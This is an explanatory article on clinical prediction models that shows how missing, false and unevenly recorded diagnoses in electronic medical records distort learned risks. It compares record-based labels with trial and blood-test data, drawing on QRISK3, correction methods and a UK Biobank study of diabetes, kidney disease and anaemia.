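# Why Electronic Medical Record Data Can Mislead Clinical Prediction Models, and When Clinical Trial Data Do Better

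## How clinical prediction models are built and where their data come from

A clinical prediction model is a formula or machine-learning model that uses facts about a patient, such as age or a blood test result, to estimate a probability. These facts are called predictors. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call a model diagnostic if it estimates the probability of a present condition, such as a blood clot in a patient with a swollen leg, and prognostic if it estimates the probability of a future event, such as a heart attack within ten years.

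Developers build a model from data on past patients whose outcomes they already know. Many use electronic medical records (EMRs), often called electronic health records (EHRs), which are the digital files that clinicians and billing staff keep on patients. Others use randomised clinical trials (RCTs), which assign treatment by chance and measure outcomes under a written protocol.

QRISK, for example, is a calculator that British doctors use at routine health checks to estimate a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease, such as a heart attack or stroke, over the next ten years. A score of 10% means that about 10 in every 100 people with the same answers will develop the disease in that time. In the British Heart Foundation's *QRISK* guide for patients, a score under 10% counts as low risk and a score of 20% or more as high, and a doctor may suggest a statin, a cholesterol-lowering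 drug, to people in between. The national guideline, NICE's *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), recommends that doctors in England use the current version, QRISK3, for people aged 25 to 84 without cardiovascular disease.

### Building a model, step by step

To build QRISK3, its developers first selected people aged 25 to 84 from general practices in England that contribute their records to a research database. They excluded anyone who already had cardiovascular disease or took a statin, which left 7.89 million people from 981 practices.

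Next they fixed a moment of prediction, called time zero. In principle, the model's inputs should all date from before time zero, and the outcomes it predicts from after it. In a trial, the day of enrolment is an obvious time zero, but a medical record has no equivalent. It opens when the patient first contacts the practice, usually before any blood pressure or laboratory values have been recorded. The QRISK3 developers set each patient's time zero at the latest of four dates: the 25th birthday, one year after registering with the practice, one year after the practice installed its computer system, or 1 January 1998. In *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* (2022), researchers in Leiden and Utrecht instead used a one-year run-in period. They collected what Dutch practices had recorded about each patient during that year, averaged any repeated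 readings, and set time zero at the end of the year.

The predictors in QRISK3 are age, ethnic origin, a measure of neighbourhood deprivation, smoking, blood pressure, body mass index, a cholesterol ratio and a list of diagnoses and drugs. Only about 27% of the QRISK3 patients had body mass index, blood pressure, smoking status and cholesterol ratio all recorded. The developers filled the gaps by multiple imputation, which estimates each missing value several times from the patient's other entries, so that the spread of the estimates reflects the uncertainty. They made an exception to the time-zero rule for cholesterol, accepting a reading taken after that date if it came before any heart diagnosis or statin prescription.

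Each patient also needs an outcome label, the entry in the training data that records whether the outcome occurred. In QRISK3, patients counted as having cardiovascular disease if a code for coronary heart disease, stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief stroke-like episode) appeared in their general practice, hospital admission or death records. Everyone else counted as free of the disease for the period their records covered. A recorded diagnosis, either a diagnosis code or a prescription that implies the diagnosis, can be missing for a person who has the disease or present for one who doesn't.

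Fitting a model means finding the weights that bring its predictions as close as possible to the labels. QRISK3 uses Cox regression, a standard method for outcomes that occur over time. Let S be the share of reference patients who reach ten years without the disease, and let h be the rate at which people like a given patient develop the disease, relative to the reference patients. This relative rate, or hazard, comes from a weighted sum of the predictors, h = exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …), and the ten-year risk is 1 − S^h. If S is 0.95 and a patient's predictors double the hazard, the risk is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, just under the 10% at which NICE tells practices to give people priority for a full assessment. Machine-learning models replace the weighted sum with more flexible methods, such as hundreds of decision trees, but they are fitted to the same labels.

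### Testing a model

A prediction model will look more accurate than it is when tested on the patients used to fit it, because its weights partly reflect chance patterns in those patients that will not recur in the next group. Statisticians call this overfitting. It is worst when the model is complicated and few patients have the outcome.

One of the two most important measures of a model's performance is the AUC (area under the curve, often called the "c statistic"). It is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher risk than a random patient without it. For example, a model might predict the risk of a heart attack for five patients. The two who went on to have one had predicted risks of 30% and 12%, and the three who did not had risks of 20%, 8% and 5%. There are six ways to pair a patient who had a heart attack with one who did not, and the model gave the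 heart attack patient the higher risk in five of them, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 20%, about 20 of them should have the outcome; if only 10 do, the model overestimates risk. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If all five risks in the example above were halved, the order of the patients would stay the same, so the AUC would still be 0.83, even though every prediction had changed. Researchers often summarize calibration with two numbers, an intercept and a slope. The intercept should be 0, and it rises above 0 when predicted risks are too low overall. The slope should be 1, and it falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients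 and too low for low-risk ones.

To get a realistic estimate of a model's performance without collecting new data, developers use cross-validation. With 1,000 patients, they might make five groups of 200, build a model on four groups, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every group once. They average the five results to get the estimate, then build the final model on all 1,000 patients. A useful variant leaves out a whole region or hospital at a time. Collins and colleagues give the example of a model for patients with covid-19 that was developed with data from nine UK regions. In each round, the developers built the model on eight regions and tested it on the ninth.

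External validation tests a finished model on patients from a different place, time or study than the patients used to build it. The QRISK3 developers held back 328 general practices for testing, but those practices belonged to the same database as the rest. Collins and colleagues count any test within one data source as internal validation, which makes this test internal by their definition. They also dislike the phrase "a validated model", because performance varies from one hospital or decade to the next and no single test can prove a model valid everywhere.

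All of these tests compare predictions with outcome labels. If the labels are wrong in the same way throughout a database, cross-validation within that database will not reveal it, because the groups used to build and test the model contain the same errors.

### How an entry gets into a medical record

Suppose a 52-year-old woman feels tightness in her chest when she climbs stairs. Whether this enters her record depends first on whether she makes an appointment. If she does, the doctor decides whether to take her blood pressure, whether to order a cholesterol test, and whether to code the problem as chest pain, angina or perhaps anxiety. If she is admitted to hospital, staff there add more codes, some of them for billing. A neighbour whose arteries are in the same condition, but who ignores the symptom, has no entry for it.

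*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025) describes three stages in preparing hospital data for a prediction model. First, staff or devices record values in one of the hospital's databases. Engineers then extract the data into simplified tables. Finally, the model's developers clean the tables and turn them into predictors and labels. Errors can enter at every stage. For example, some databases contain admissions for fictitious patients, which technicians created to test new software.

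Hospitals collect data for daily care, national comparisons between hospitals and reimbursement, and staff tend to document an item more carefully when it also feeds a national quality report. Which tests a patient gets depends on the patient's condition and the hospital's procedures. Doctors and nurses also learn things in conversation that they never enter in a data field. In primary care, the Dutch researchers point to time pressure and to the fact that clinicians had a reason to obtain practically every value in a record. A blood pressure reading, for example, usually means that someone thought blood pressure worth checking, so values are rarely missing by accident.

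### How an entry gets into trial data

Suppose the same woman joins a trial of a blood pressure drug. Months before she arrives, the trial's organisers have written a protocol setting out its aims, design and methods. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that a protocol should cover. For each outcome, the protocol should name the variable (such as systolic blood pressure), the form in which the analysts will use it (such as the change since the start) and the time point. It should also give a timetable of visits, often with a margin such as 30 days plus or minus three. The woman and everyone else in the trial attend on those days whether they feel ill or well.

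At a trial visit, someone trained in the procedure takes the measurement. If the outcome is a matter of judgement, such as the severity of depression, a trained rater asks each participant the same questions. The result goes on a case report form, which ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026), the international standard for drug trials, defines as a tool for recording the information that the protocol requires on each participant. Pajouheshnia, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) add in *When and how to use data from randomised trials* that a well-designed form can help keep out impossible values. In some trials, a central committee also decides whether each reported heart attack or stroke really was one.

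Monitors, who must not be involved in running the trial at the site they check, then compare a sample of the reported data with the original documents. Under the ICH standard, they look for missing values, outliers, and data that vary less than real data should, which can be a sign of fabrication. The protocol should also include a plan for collecting outcomes from people who stop taking the drug. Medical records have no equivalent, so a patient who stops taking a drug and stops coming leaves no further entries.

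Baseline data are what the trial team records about each participant before treatment starts. They usually include age, sex, medical history and first measurements, and the CONSORT (2025) reporting checklist lists a table of them among the items every published trial should report. To build a prediction model from a trial, researchers take the predictors from the baseline data and the outcome label from a later scheduled visit.

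The two kinds of data overlap more than this suggests. The original documents behind a trial's data can include participants' ordinary medical records, and some trials copy laboratory results straight from an EMR. The guidelines describe how a trial should run, but Chan and colleagues note that many protocols fail to describe even their primary outcomes adequately. Trial data differ from EMR data because someone decided in advance what to measure, in whom and when.

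### Why developers build on records

The most obvious reason to use medical records is their size. Few research teams could recruit 7.89 million volunteers and follow them for years, but a database of general practice records already covers that many patients. Pajouheshnia and colleagues observe that experts usually recommend collecting data specifically for a model, but that this is often too expensive. Records also include people who would never join a study or whom a study would turn away, such as frail patients with several diseases.

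One reason to build a model on medical record data is that doctors will use it on the same kind of data. NICE tells general practices to first estimate heart risk from whatever their electronic records already contain, and to use that estimate to decide whom to invite for a full assessment. A hospital model typically runs when a new laboratory result arrives or at a fixed hour, on data that the software pulls with the same code the developers used. A model built on careful research measurements may do worse on hurried clinic readings than one built on such readings.

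That argument is a good one for predictors, but it does not carry over to the outcome label. The woman with the tight chest wants to know whether she will have a heart attack, and the label in the training data shows only whether somebody coded one. The difference may be small for a disease that nearly always puts people in hospital. But if many people with a condition never see a doctor about it, a model could give its highest scores to patients who visit often and have many tests, and those scores would look just as precise. The question for any model trained on records is therefore when it learns the patient's condition and when it learns how clinicians came to record that condition.

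## Theory: what missing and wrong outcomes do to a model

### The recording formula

Three numbers determine what a model will learn about the patients in a database who share the same predictor values, x, such as 60-year-old women who smoke and have a systolic blood pressure of 150. The true risk, p(x), is the share of these patients who have the outcome. The recording probability, s(x), is the chance that the EMR records the outcome for a patient who has it. The false-record rate, f(x), is the chance that the EMR records the outcome for a patient who doesn't have it, for instance because a doctor entered the code when ordering a test to rule the disease out.

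A patient can therefore get a positive label in two ways. A share p(x) have the outcome, and the EMR captures a fraction s(x) of them. The remaining 1 − p(x) do not have it, and the EMR wrongly lists a fraction f(x) of those. Adding the two gives the rate of positive labels:

g(x) = s(x)p(x) + f(x)(1 − p(x))

With enough patients and a flexible enough method, a model's predictions will approach g(x), because the model is fitted only to the labels. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove the relation between g(x) and p(x) for labels of any kind and give its inverse, p(x) = (g(x) − f(x)) / (s(x) − f(x)). A developer who knew both error rates could recover every true risk if the EMR lists the outcome more often for patients who have it than for patients who don't.

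The mildest case is an EMR with no false records and the same s for everyone. Then g(x) = s·p(x), so if s is 0.8, true risks of 5%, 10% and 20% become 4%, 8% and 16%. The patients stay in the right order, and dividing by s recovers the true risks. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) covers this correction in its survey of methods for data in which only some positive cases are labelled. In England, around 30% of people with type 2 diabetes have no diagnosis, according to *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026). If those people were a random sample of everyone with the disease, a predicted 7% chance of a recorded diagnosis would mean a 10% chance of diabetes.

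False records of a disease raise the risk a model learns, and they matter most when the disease is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and the EMR records it for 70% of them and for 1% of everyone else. The data then contain 70 correct positive labels and 99 false ones, so most patients labeled as having the disease don't have it.

When s varies between patients, the model may or may not still rank them correctly by risk. Some diseases are easier to notice in patients at higher risk. If the EMR captures half the cases among patients with a 5% risk and 90% among patients with a 20% risk, the model learns risks of 2.5% and 18%. This exaggerates the difference but keeps the order right. Bekker and Davis prove that the order is always right if s rises with the true risk and depends on nothing else. The order can be wrong when s also depends on something else, such as how often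 a patient sees a doctor. A patient with a 12% risk and a recording probability of 0.6 gets a score of 7.2%, which is below the 8.1% of a patient with a 9% risk and a recording probability of 0.9.

### Two groups with the same risk

Suppose an EMR covers two groups of 5,000 patients, and the true risk is 10% in both, so 500 people in each group will have the outcome. The EMR captures 90% of these events in the first group and 60% in the second, where people see doctors less often. It lists 450 events in the first group and 300 in the second, so the model learns risks of 9% and 6%. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 7.5%, they will treat the whole first group and no one in the second.

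The usual tests would not catch this. The model's calibration looks perfect because the recorded rates are 9% and 6%, exactly as it predicts. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with a recorded outcome above a random patient without one, with ties counting as half. Of the 750 patients with a recorded outcome, 450 (60%) are in the well-recorded group, and of the 9,250 without one, 4,700 (51%) are in the other group. The model therefore ranks 30.5% of pairs correctly. In another 49.8%, both patients are from the same group and their scores tie, so the AUC is 0.305 + 0.249, or about 0.55. Measured against the true outcomes, it would be 0.50, because the groups have the same risk and the model uses no other information about the patients. The extra 0.05 comes from predicting whose outcome gets recorded in the EMR.

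Hiding the group from the model would give everyone in this example a predicted risk of 7.5%, which is fairer but still too low. In real data, the model can often still tell the groups apart, because other predictors differ between them.

In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) study the most common way such differences arise. Many developers take their labels from laboratory tests and count untested patients as negative. Several sepsis models do this because the definition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, depends on test results. Training only on tested patients would avoid the false negatives, but the model might then apply only to the small share of patients doctors test.

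Chang and colleagues define undertesting as doctors testing one group less than another at the same level of risk. They prove that it creates no gap in ranking performance between two groups with the same distribution of predictors and the same relationship between predictors and disease, because no model could tell the groups apart. They consider these conditions unlikely in medicine. When the groups differ, the effect depends on which group is undertested. In one of their settings, where predictor values differ between groups but patients with the same values have the same risk, undertesting the lower-risk group creates no gap.

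They also describe a feedback loop. If doctors use the scores to decide whom to test, patients with low scores get fewer tests, and the EMR captures even fewer of their cases. If the capture rate in the second group above fell from 60% to 40%, a model retrained on the new data would learn a risk of 4%.

### No record and no follow-up

So far, a patient with no recorded outcome has counted as not having had the outcome. Some developers instead drop patients whose outcome nobody measured, which causes a different error.

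Suppose 1,000 patients start a treatment and 400 of them, or 40%, recover. People who feel well have less reason to come back, so the clinic records the outcome for only 200 of the 400 who recovered and for 420 of the 600 who did not. A developer who drops the patients with no recorded outcome sees 200 recoveries among 620 patients, a rate of 32%. Counting those patients as not recovered would give 200 in 1,000, or 20%.

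The size of the first error depends on a/b, where a is the chance that the clinic records the outcome of a patient who recovers, and b is the same chance for a patient who does not. Dropping the unrecorded patients multiplies the true odds of recovery by a/b. Here the true odds are 400 to 600, or 0.67, and a/b is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71, so the learned odds are 0.48 and the learned rate is 32%. If a and b are equal, the clinic can miss most outcomes without distorting the rate, although the estimate becomes less precise. If a/b is the same for everyone but not 1, the rate is wrong but the model can still rank patients correctly. If patients who do badly are more likely to leave, the error goes the other way and the treatment looks better than it is.

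A record that stops partway falls between these two cases. The clinic followed the patient and recorded no outcome before the data ended. Cox regression, the method behind QRISK3, uses the time the patient was under observation and assumes that people who leave go on to have the same risk as similar people who stay. Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, treat the problem as one of missing labels. Doctors can diagnose autism well into adulthood, so a child whose record ends at age six without a diagnosis may still get one. In the recording formula, s(x) is then the chance that the diagnosis comes before the record ends.

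### Three types of missing data

Statisticians classify missing values by what the chance of a gap depends on. Data are missing completely at random if that chance is unrelated to the patient, as when a freezer fails and spoils a day's blood samples. They are missing at random if the chance depends only on recorded data, so that gaps are random among patients with the same recorded data. They are missing not at random if, even among such patients, the chance of a gap still depends on the missing value itself.

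The difference matters a great deal for a model. Suppose the 1,000 patients above consist of 500 younger people, of whom 60% recover, and 500 older people, of whom 20% do. The clinic follows up 38% of the younger and 86% of the older, whether or not they recover. It would then have outcomes for 190 younger patients, 114 of whom recovered, and 430 older patients, 86 of whom recovered. The totals are 200 recoveries and 420 non-recoveries, the same as in the first version of the example. But now the outcomes are missing at random given age, and a model that includes age will learn the correct rates of 60% and 20%. If patients stay away because they feel better, whatever their age, the outcomes are missing not at random and including age will not fix the model. The clinic cannot tell from its data which of these is happening, because that would require the outcomes nobody recorded.

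Diagnoses need their own version of this scheme. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out that an EMR label is never missing completely at random, because only people with the disease can get a correct one. They instead distinguish three ways in which people with the disease may come to be labeled. Labeling may be pure chance, so s is constant. It may depend on the patient's recorded attributes, so s varies with x. Or it may depend on the patient's real probability of disease even after accounting for those attributes. The recording formula leaves out this last case because it has a single s(x) for each set of predictors.

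### Predictors that doctors chose to measure

Predictor values can also be missing, and knowing that a value is missing can improve predictions. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) gives the example of a general practitioner who orders cholesterol tests only for patients who seem to be at risk. Patients without a cholesterol value then have a better outlook than patients with one, whatever the result. This is called informative missingness, and a developer can use it by adding a yes-or-no predictor for whether the value is missing. The benefit lasts only as long as doctors keep ordering tests in the same way, and a doctor who learns that the model uses cholesterol may start measuring it in everyone.

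Groenwold illustrated the problem with artificial data on 20,000 patients, about 34% of whom had the outcome. Each patient had two risk factors. A model could use the first only if it had been measured, and the second, like a doctor's impression of a patient, was never recorded. High values of either factor made the outcome more likely and also made it more likely that the first factor was measured. As a result, about half the patients had no value for the first factor, and most of these were at lower risk. Groenwold built a model with a flag for missing values and applied it to 20,000 new patients, changing only the rule for who got measured.

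| Who has the predictor measured in the new patients | AUC | Average error in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of patients as before | 0.699 | −0.4 percentage points |
| Everyone | 0.663 | +10.4 points |
| A random half | 0.541 | −2.4 points |
| No one | 0.500 | −15.1 points |

As long as doctors' testing habits stayed the same, the flagged model beat a model built and tested on complete data, which had an AUC of 0.663, because the flag carried information about the hidden risk factor that the measured one lacked. Once measurement became random, the flag was noise and the model lost most of its skill. When everyone was measured, the model overestimated risk by ten points, because it had learned the risk associated with each value from the sicker patients doctors used to test.

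Groenwold also tried multiple imputation, which kept the AUC at 0.663 when a random half of the values were missing. But the imputation used each patient's outcome, which a doctor applying the model would not yet know. The simulation used a single artificial dataset, so it shows that the effect can occur but gives little indication of its usual size. Groenwold suggests that the size will depend on how the model is presented to doctors. If it runs in the background and flags high-risk patients, they may never learn which predictors it uses, whereas a printed score chart lists them.

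*Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (Delord, 2026) examines what imputation does when doctors choose whom to test. Its main example is lactate, a blood marker that intensive care doctors measure when they suspect sepsis or failing circulation. Doctors had measured it within a day in about half of 11,362 intensive care stays. Of the patients with a measurement, 18.4% died in hospital, compared with 10.3% of the rest.

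Delord separates two reasons for ordering the test. If doctors go by facts already in the model, such as age and heart rate, the missing results do no harm, because measured and unmeasured patients with the same age and heart rate have the same risk. If doctors go by facts outside the model, such as whether the patient is on a ventilator, measured patients are sicker than unmeasured patients with the same predictor values. Imputation fills in the missing results using the measured patients, so it makes the unmeasured patients look sicker than they are. In Delord's simulations, selection on facts in the model produced no error, while selection on outside facts alone overstated the risk of unmeasured patients by about five percentage points.

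Delord proves that, in unmeasured patients, imputation makes the same average error as a model built without lactate on the measured patients. The model without lactate predicted that 12.3% of the unmeasured patients would die, and 10.3% did, an error of 1.95 percentage points. With imputed lactate values, the error was 2.00 points. Delord therefore advises developers to recalibrate separately for patients with and without the measurement, which is possible because the EMR records in-hospital deaths for both groups. Recalibration corrects only the average error, however. Individual predictions still depend on the assumption that lactate has the same distribution, and the same link to death, in unmeasured patients as in measured patients with the same predictors. Nobody can check that assumption without lactate values for the unmeasured patients.

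### Patients who never enter the database

A hospital's EMR contains only people who came to that hospital. In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) calculate an upper bound on how badly a model trained on such records could perform in the wider population, but they do not try to correct the model.

The developer starts with causes of selection whose distribution in the population is known, for example from a census. If 50% of the population has a low income but only 30% of the hospital's patients do, each low-income patient counts 1.67 times (50/30). For other causes, such as disability, the developer may know only the population average. The method searches the hospital's data for the variables it needs to match those averages. For each patient, it then takes the value of these variables that would make the patient's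 combination of predictors and outcome most common, and raises the patient's weight accordingly. The model's average error with these worst-case weights is the ceiling.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 255,612 participants in All of Us, an American research programme. They simulated a biased selection from this group and compared the ceiling with the model's real error in the full group. The real error was at or below the ceiling in 97% of the tests, and at or below the estimate from the best standard reweighting method in 82%.

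The main assumption is that the list of causes is complete, so that among people who are alike on those causes, patients in the database are no sicker or healthier than people outside it. Every kind of person in the population must also have some chance of being included. Liu and colleagues offer diagnostics for both assumptions, but these are approximate because the developer has no individual outcome data for people outside the database. In their simulations, the ceiling could be too low when samples were small or selection was strong. The method also depends on the labels being correct. All of Us takes its outcomes from linked medical records, so the ceiling accounts for people missing from the database but not for diagnoses missing from the records.

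### Estimating the true risk from incomplete records

Even with no false records, the data identify only the product s(x)p(x). A recorded rate of 6% is consistent with a true risk of 6% and perfect recording, a true risk of 10% and 60% recording, or a true risk of 60% and 10% recording. Data from more patients would make the 6% estimate more precise but would not help distinguish these cases. Weng and Engelhard note that a developer could even swap the two functions, treating the risk as the recording probability and vice versa, and the fit would be just as good. Every correction therefore needs an assumption from outside the records.

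Methods for learning from positive and unlabelled cases treat a patient without a diagnosis as unknown instead of negative. Most of them assume that s is constant and need a value for it, which can come from outside the records, for example from a survey that tests a random sample of the population. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto proposed in 2008 to estimate s from the records themselves, by averaging the model's predictions over the patients who have a diagnosis. That works only if those patients were practically certain to have the disease, given their predictors. If everyone has a true risk of 10% and the EMR captures 80% of cases, the model predicts 8% for everyone, and the method would estimate s at 8% and everyone's risk at 100%. Predictors of future disease are rarely good enough to avoid this error.

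Researchers have also looked for ways to test whether s is constant, as in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024). Any such test must assume something about the true risks, because any data could come from an EMR that captures every case. The true risks would then equal the recorded rates, and s would be constant at 1.

A more flexible method lets s vary, but only with some of the predictors. At least one predictor must affect the disease and have no effect on its recording. Weng and Engelhard tried this on 4,000 simulated patients with four predictors, two that affected the disease and two that affected the time to diagnosis. When they specified which two affected diagnosis, the method ranked patients nearly as well as a model trained on the true outcomes. It failed completely when they let s depend on all four. Such a predictor may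 be hard to find in medicine, because doctors order tests based on the same risk factors that make disease likely.

Dates of diagnosis can replace that knowledge. Mixture cure models estimate both whether a patient will ever have the condition and how long the diagnosis takes. They need follow-up long enough for new diagnoses to stop, so that the people still undiagnosed do not have the condition. If follow-up is short, a rare condition and a slowly diagnosed one look much the same. Weng and Engelhard found that timing gave an advantage only when the length of follow-up depended on patients' characteristics and the developer did not know which ones.

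Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues use the stage of disease at diagnosis as another clue. If doctors usually find a disease late in one group, early cases in that group probably went unnoticed for a long time. Their method is a causal hidden Markov model, in which each person moves through three unobserved stages: no disease, early disease and late disease. In each six-month period a person may get a test, with a probability that depends on the stage and on characteristics such as having diabetes. A positive test leads to a diagnosis. From the pattern of test results, the method estimates how often doctors test each group. It then assigns undiagnosed people in the less-tested groups the extra diagnoses expected if doctors tested them as often as a closely watched reference group. The developer trains an ordinary prediction model on these amended labels.

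In a simulation of 50,000 patients, a fifth belonged to a group whose early cases were tested half as often as other people's. An ordinary model underestimated that group's risk, with 1.34 actual cases for every case it predicted. Hiding group membership from the model lowered this ratio only to 1.30, because another predictor was correlated with the group. The correction lowered it to 1.01.

The method assumes that the disease never reverses, that testing rates stay constant over time and that tests are always right. When the simulated tests missed 10% of early and 5% of late cases, the ratio was 1.20, still better than without the correction. The method also assumes that the disease progresses equally fast in everyone, which is the hardest assumption to defend. A group with many late diagnoses may get few tests or have a faster disease, and the records could look the same either way. When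 Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues made the disease progress faster in the undertested group, the correction overshot and the ratio fell to 0.90.

They then applied the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 participants in UK Biobank, a large British cohort with linked general practice records. People with diabetes had about ten times the odds of getting a urine test for kidney damage in any six-month period. The correction reduced the weight of diabetes in the prediction model from 0.68 to 0.39, suggesting that much of its apparent effect on kidney disease came from extra testing. Among people without diabetes, the ratio of actual to predicted cases improved from 1.55 to 1.01.

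But the "actual" cases in those ratios include the diagnoses that the hidden Markov model had added. A ratio of 1.01 shows that the final model agrees with the hidden Markov model, and it would be just as close to 1 if the hidden Markov model were wrong. Earlier British research gives the method some support. It found that about half of cases had a diagnosis, and the method estimated 58% after five years. A direct test needs a measurement that every participant gets whether or not a doctor asks for it. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used the blood tests at enrolment in UK Biobank in this way to test a different correction.

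## Checking records against independent measurements

UK Biobank data can be used to check medical records against independent measurements because its staff took blood from every participant at enrolment, between 2006 and 2010, and ran the same laboratory tests on every sample. Jeong and colleagues compared the results with the medical records of 186,449 participants whose general practice records covered at least the year before enrolment.

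### Abnormal blood results with no diagnosis

The study covers three conditions that doctors diagnose largely from a blood test. For diabetes, the test is HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, and the threshold is 48 mmol/mol or more. For anaemia, the test is haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and the threshold is below 12 g/dL in women and 13 g/dL in men. For kidney disease, the test is eGFR, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Jeong and colleagues required two eGFR estimates, based on two different substances in the blood, to be below 60.

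They counted a participant as having a record of a condition if an earlier diagnosis code named it, if the participant reported it at enrolment or, for diabetes and anaemia, if a practice had prescribed a drug for it. They then followed the participants who had an abnormal result but no record.

| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with a result in the disease range | 6,663 | 1,967 | 7,600 |
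| Of these, had no record at enrolment | 1,245 (19%) | 628 (32%) | 4,694 (62%) |
| Of those without a record, got one within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |

Recording was slow even though 85% to 97% of the people without a record, depending on the condition, had the same test again at their own practice. After a first abnormal result there, 81% of those with diabetes-range values had a record within a year, but only 37% of those with kidney disease and 38% of those with anaemia did. Even after a second abnormal result at least 90 days later, only 36% of the remaining kidney patients and 24% of the remaining anaemia patients had a record within a year.

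Some of these gaps probably reflect sound medical judgement. A doctor who sees a haemoglobin of 11.8 g/dL in a healthy woman may reasonably decide that she doesn't need a diagnosis. The anaemia data partly fit this explanation, because the share of people with anaemia recorded within five years rose from 23% among those less than 0.5 g/dL below the threshold to 54% among those at least 2 g/dL below it. But nearly half of the most anaemic group still had no record after five years.

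A single blood test can also pick up a temporary abnormality. UK Biobank measured some participants again in 2012 and 2013. Among those who still had no recorded diagnosis, the second result was in the disease range for 43 of 61 people whose first test indicated kidney disease, 10 of 23 for diabetes and 117 of 452 for anaemia. The 62% figure for anaemia therefore includes many people whose haemoglobin recovered without a diagnosis. UK Biobank's volunteers are also healthier and less deprived than the general population, so the percentages may differ for ordinary patients.

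### Who gets a diagnosis on record

Jeong and colleagues had a blood result for everyone, so they could estimate the recording probability directly, which a developer with only an EMR cannot do. They predicted it from variables such as age, sex, and the number of practice visits and prescriptions in the past year. Among people with diabetes-range results, 20% of the tenth with the lowest predicted probability had a record, compared with 98% of the tenth with the highest. The recording probability was also predictable for kidney disease and anaemia, though less so.

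Of the people with diabetes-range results, 99% of those whose practice had measured their HbA1c in the past year had a record of diabetes, compared with 39% of the others. Testing can lead to a recorded diagnosis, but practices also regularly test people they already know to be diabetic.

Jeong and colleagues found that anaemia was recorded more often in deprived and non-white participants, although developers often worry that records undercount disease in poorer and minority patients. Within five years, 36% of the most deprived fifth of participants got a record, compared with 25% of the least deprived fifth, and 44% of non-white participants did, compared with 30% of white participants. The same groups were also more likely to have a record at enrolment. Differences in severity did not explain these gaps, and removing the codes for inherited blood disorders such as sickle cell disease only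 narrowed the ethnic gap from 14 percentage points to 11. For diabetes, non-white participants got a record somewhat more slowly after adjustment for other characteristics, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the adjustment included severity.

These data show that a developer can't assume the direction of the error. In this population, raising the predicted anaemia risk of deprived patients to correct for supposed underdiagnosis would have made the error worse. The data do not show why the groups differed.

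### Training on diagnoses and training on blood tests

The main experiment concerns case finding, which means choosing which people without a diagnosis to test. Jeong and colleagues built models on 627 predictors from the records before enrolment, such as age, recent visits and diagnosis codes. They kept the predictors the same and changed only the label:

- **Recorded:** the person had a record of the condition by enrolment.
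- **Combined:** the person had a record or a blood result in the disease range.
- **Measured:** the blood result was in the disease range. These models trained only on people without a record.
- **Incident:** the person got a first record within one, two or five years after enrolment. These models also trained only on people without a record.

A developer with only EMR data could use just the recorded and incident labels. The researchers applied each model to people without a record who were not in its training data, picked the 10% with the highest scores, and counted how many had a blood result in the disease range. The table gives the results for gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

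| Training label | Diabetes cases per 1,000 people tested | Kidney disease cases per 1,000 | Anaemia cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model (random testing) | 7.5 | 3.7 | 30 |
| Recorded | 15.2 | 13.2 | 64.7 |
| Combined | 18.9 | 14.3 | 76.3 |
| Incident, five years | 20.8 | 15.5 | 67.7 |
| Measured | 20.5 | 17.1 | 91.6 |

Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of kidney disease and 29% fewer of anaemia than models trained on blood test results. To find one person with anaemia, a clinic would have to test 33 people chosen at random, 15 chosen using the model trained on recorded diagnoses, or 11 chosen using the model trained on blood test results.

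The gap grew under a stricter definition of disease, which suggests that most of the missed cases were not borderline ones that a doctor could rightly ignore. The model trained on recorded diagnoses found 48% fewer cases for haemoglobin below 11 g/dL and 32% fewer for HbA1c of 53 or more.

The size of the gap depends somewhat on the method. With logistic regression, which is simpler and based on a weighted sum, the gap was 22% for diabetes and 21% for anaemia. For kidney disease there was no gap at first, because the logistic model trained on blood tests performed poorly. Each training round had only about 500 positive cases, and the inputs included 512 columns of diagnosis codes. Without those columns, the gap was 17%. All the models came from cross-validation within one biobank, so nobody has yet shown that the gap is the same size elsewhere.

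The predictors most likely to reflect recording habits are those that describe how often people use health care. Removing them narrowed the gap, but mainly because the models trained on blood tests got worse. The model trained on recorded diagnoses improved slightly for diabetes and got worse for kidney disease and anaemia.

### Who the models chose to test

For diabetes, training on blood tests instead of recorded diagnoses mostly changed which ethnic groups the model selected for testing. Among non-white participants with no recorded diagnosis, the share selected rose from 26% to 74%. The share of undiagnosed cases found rose from 32% to 89% among non-white participants and stayed at 18% among white participants, so non-white participants accounted for the whole diabetes gap between the two models.

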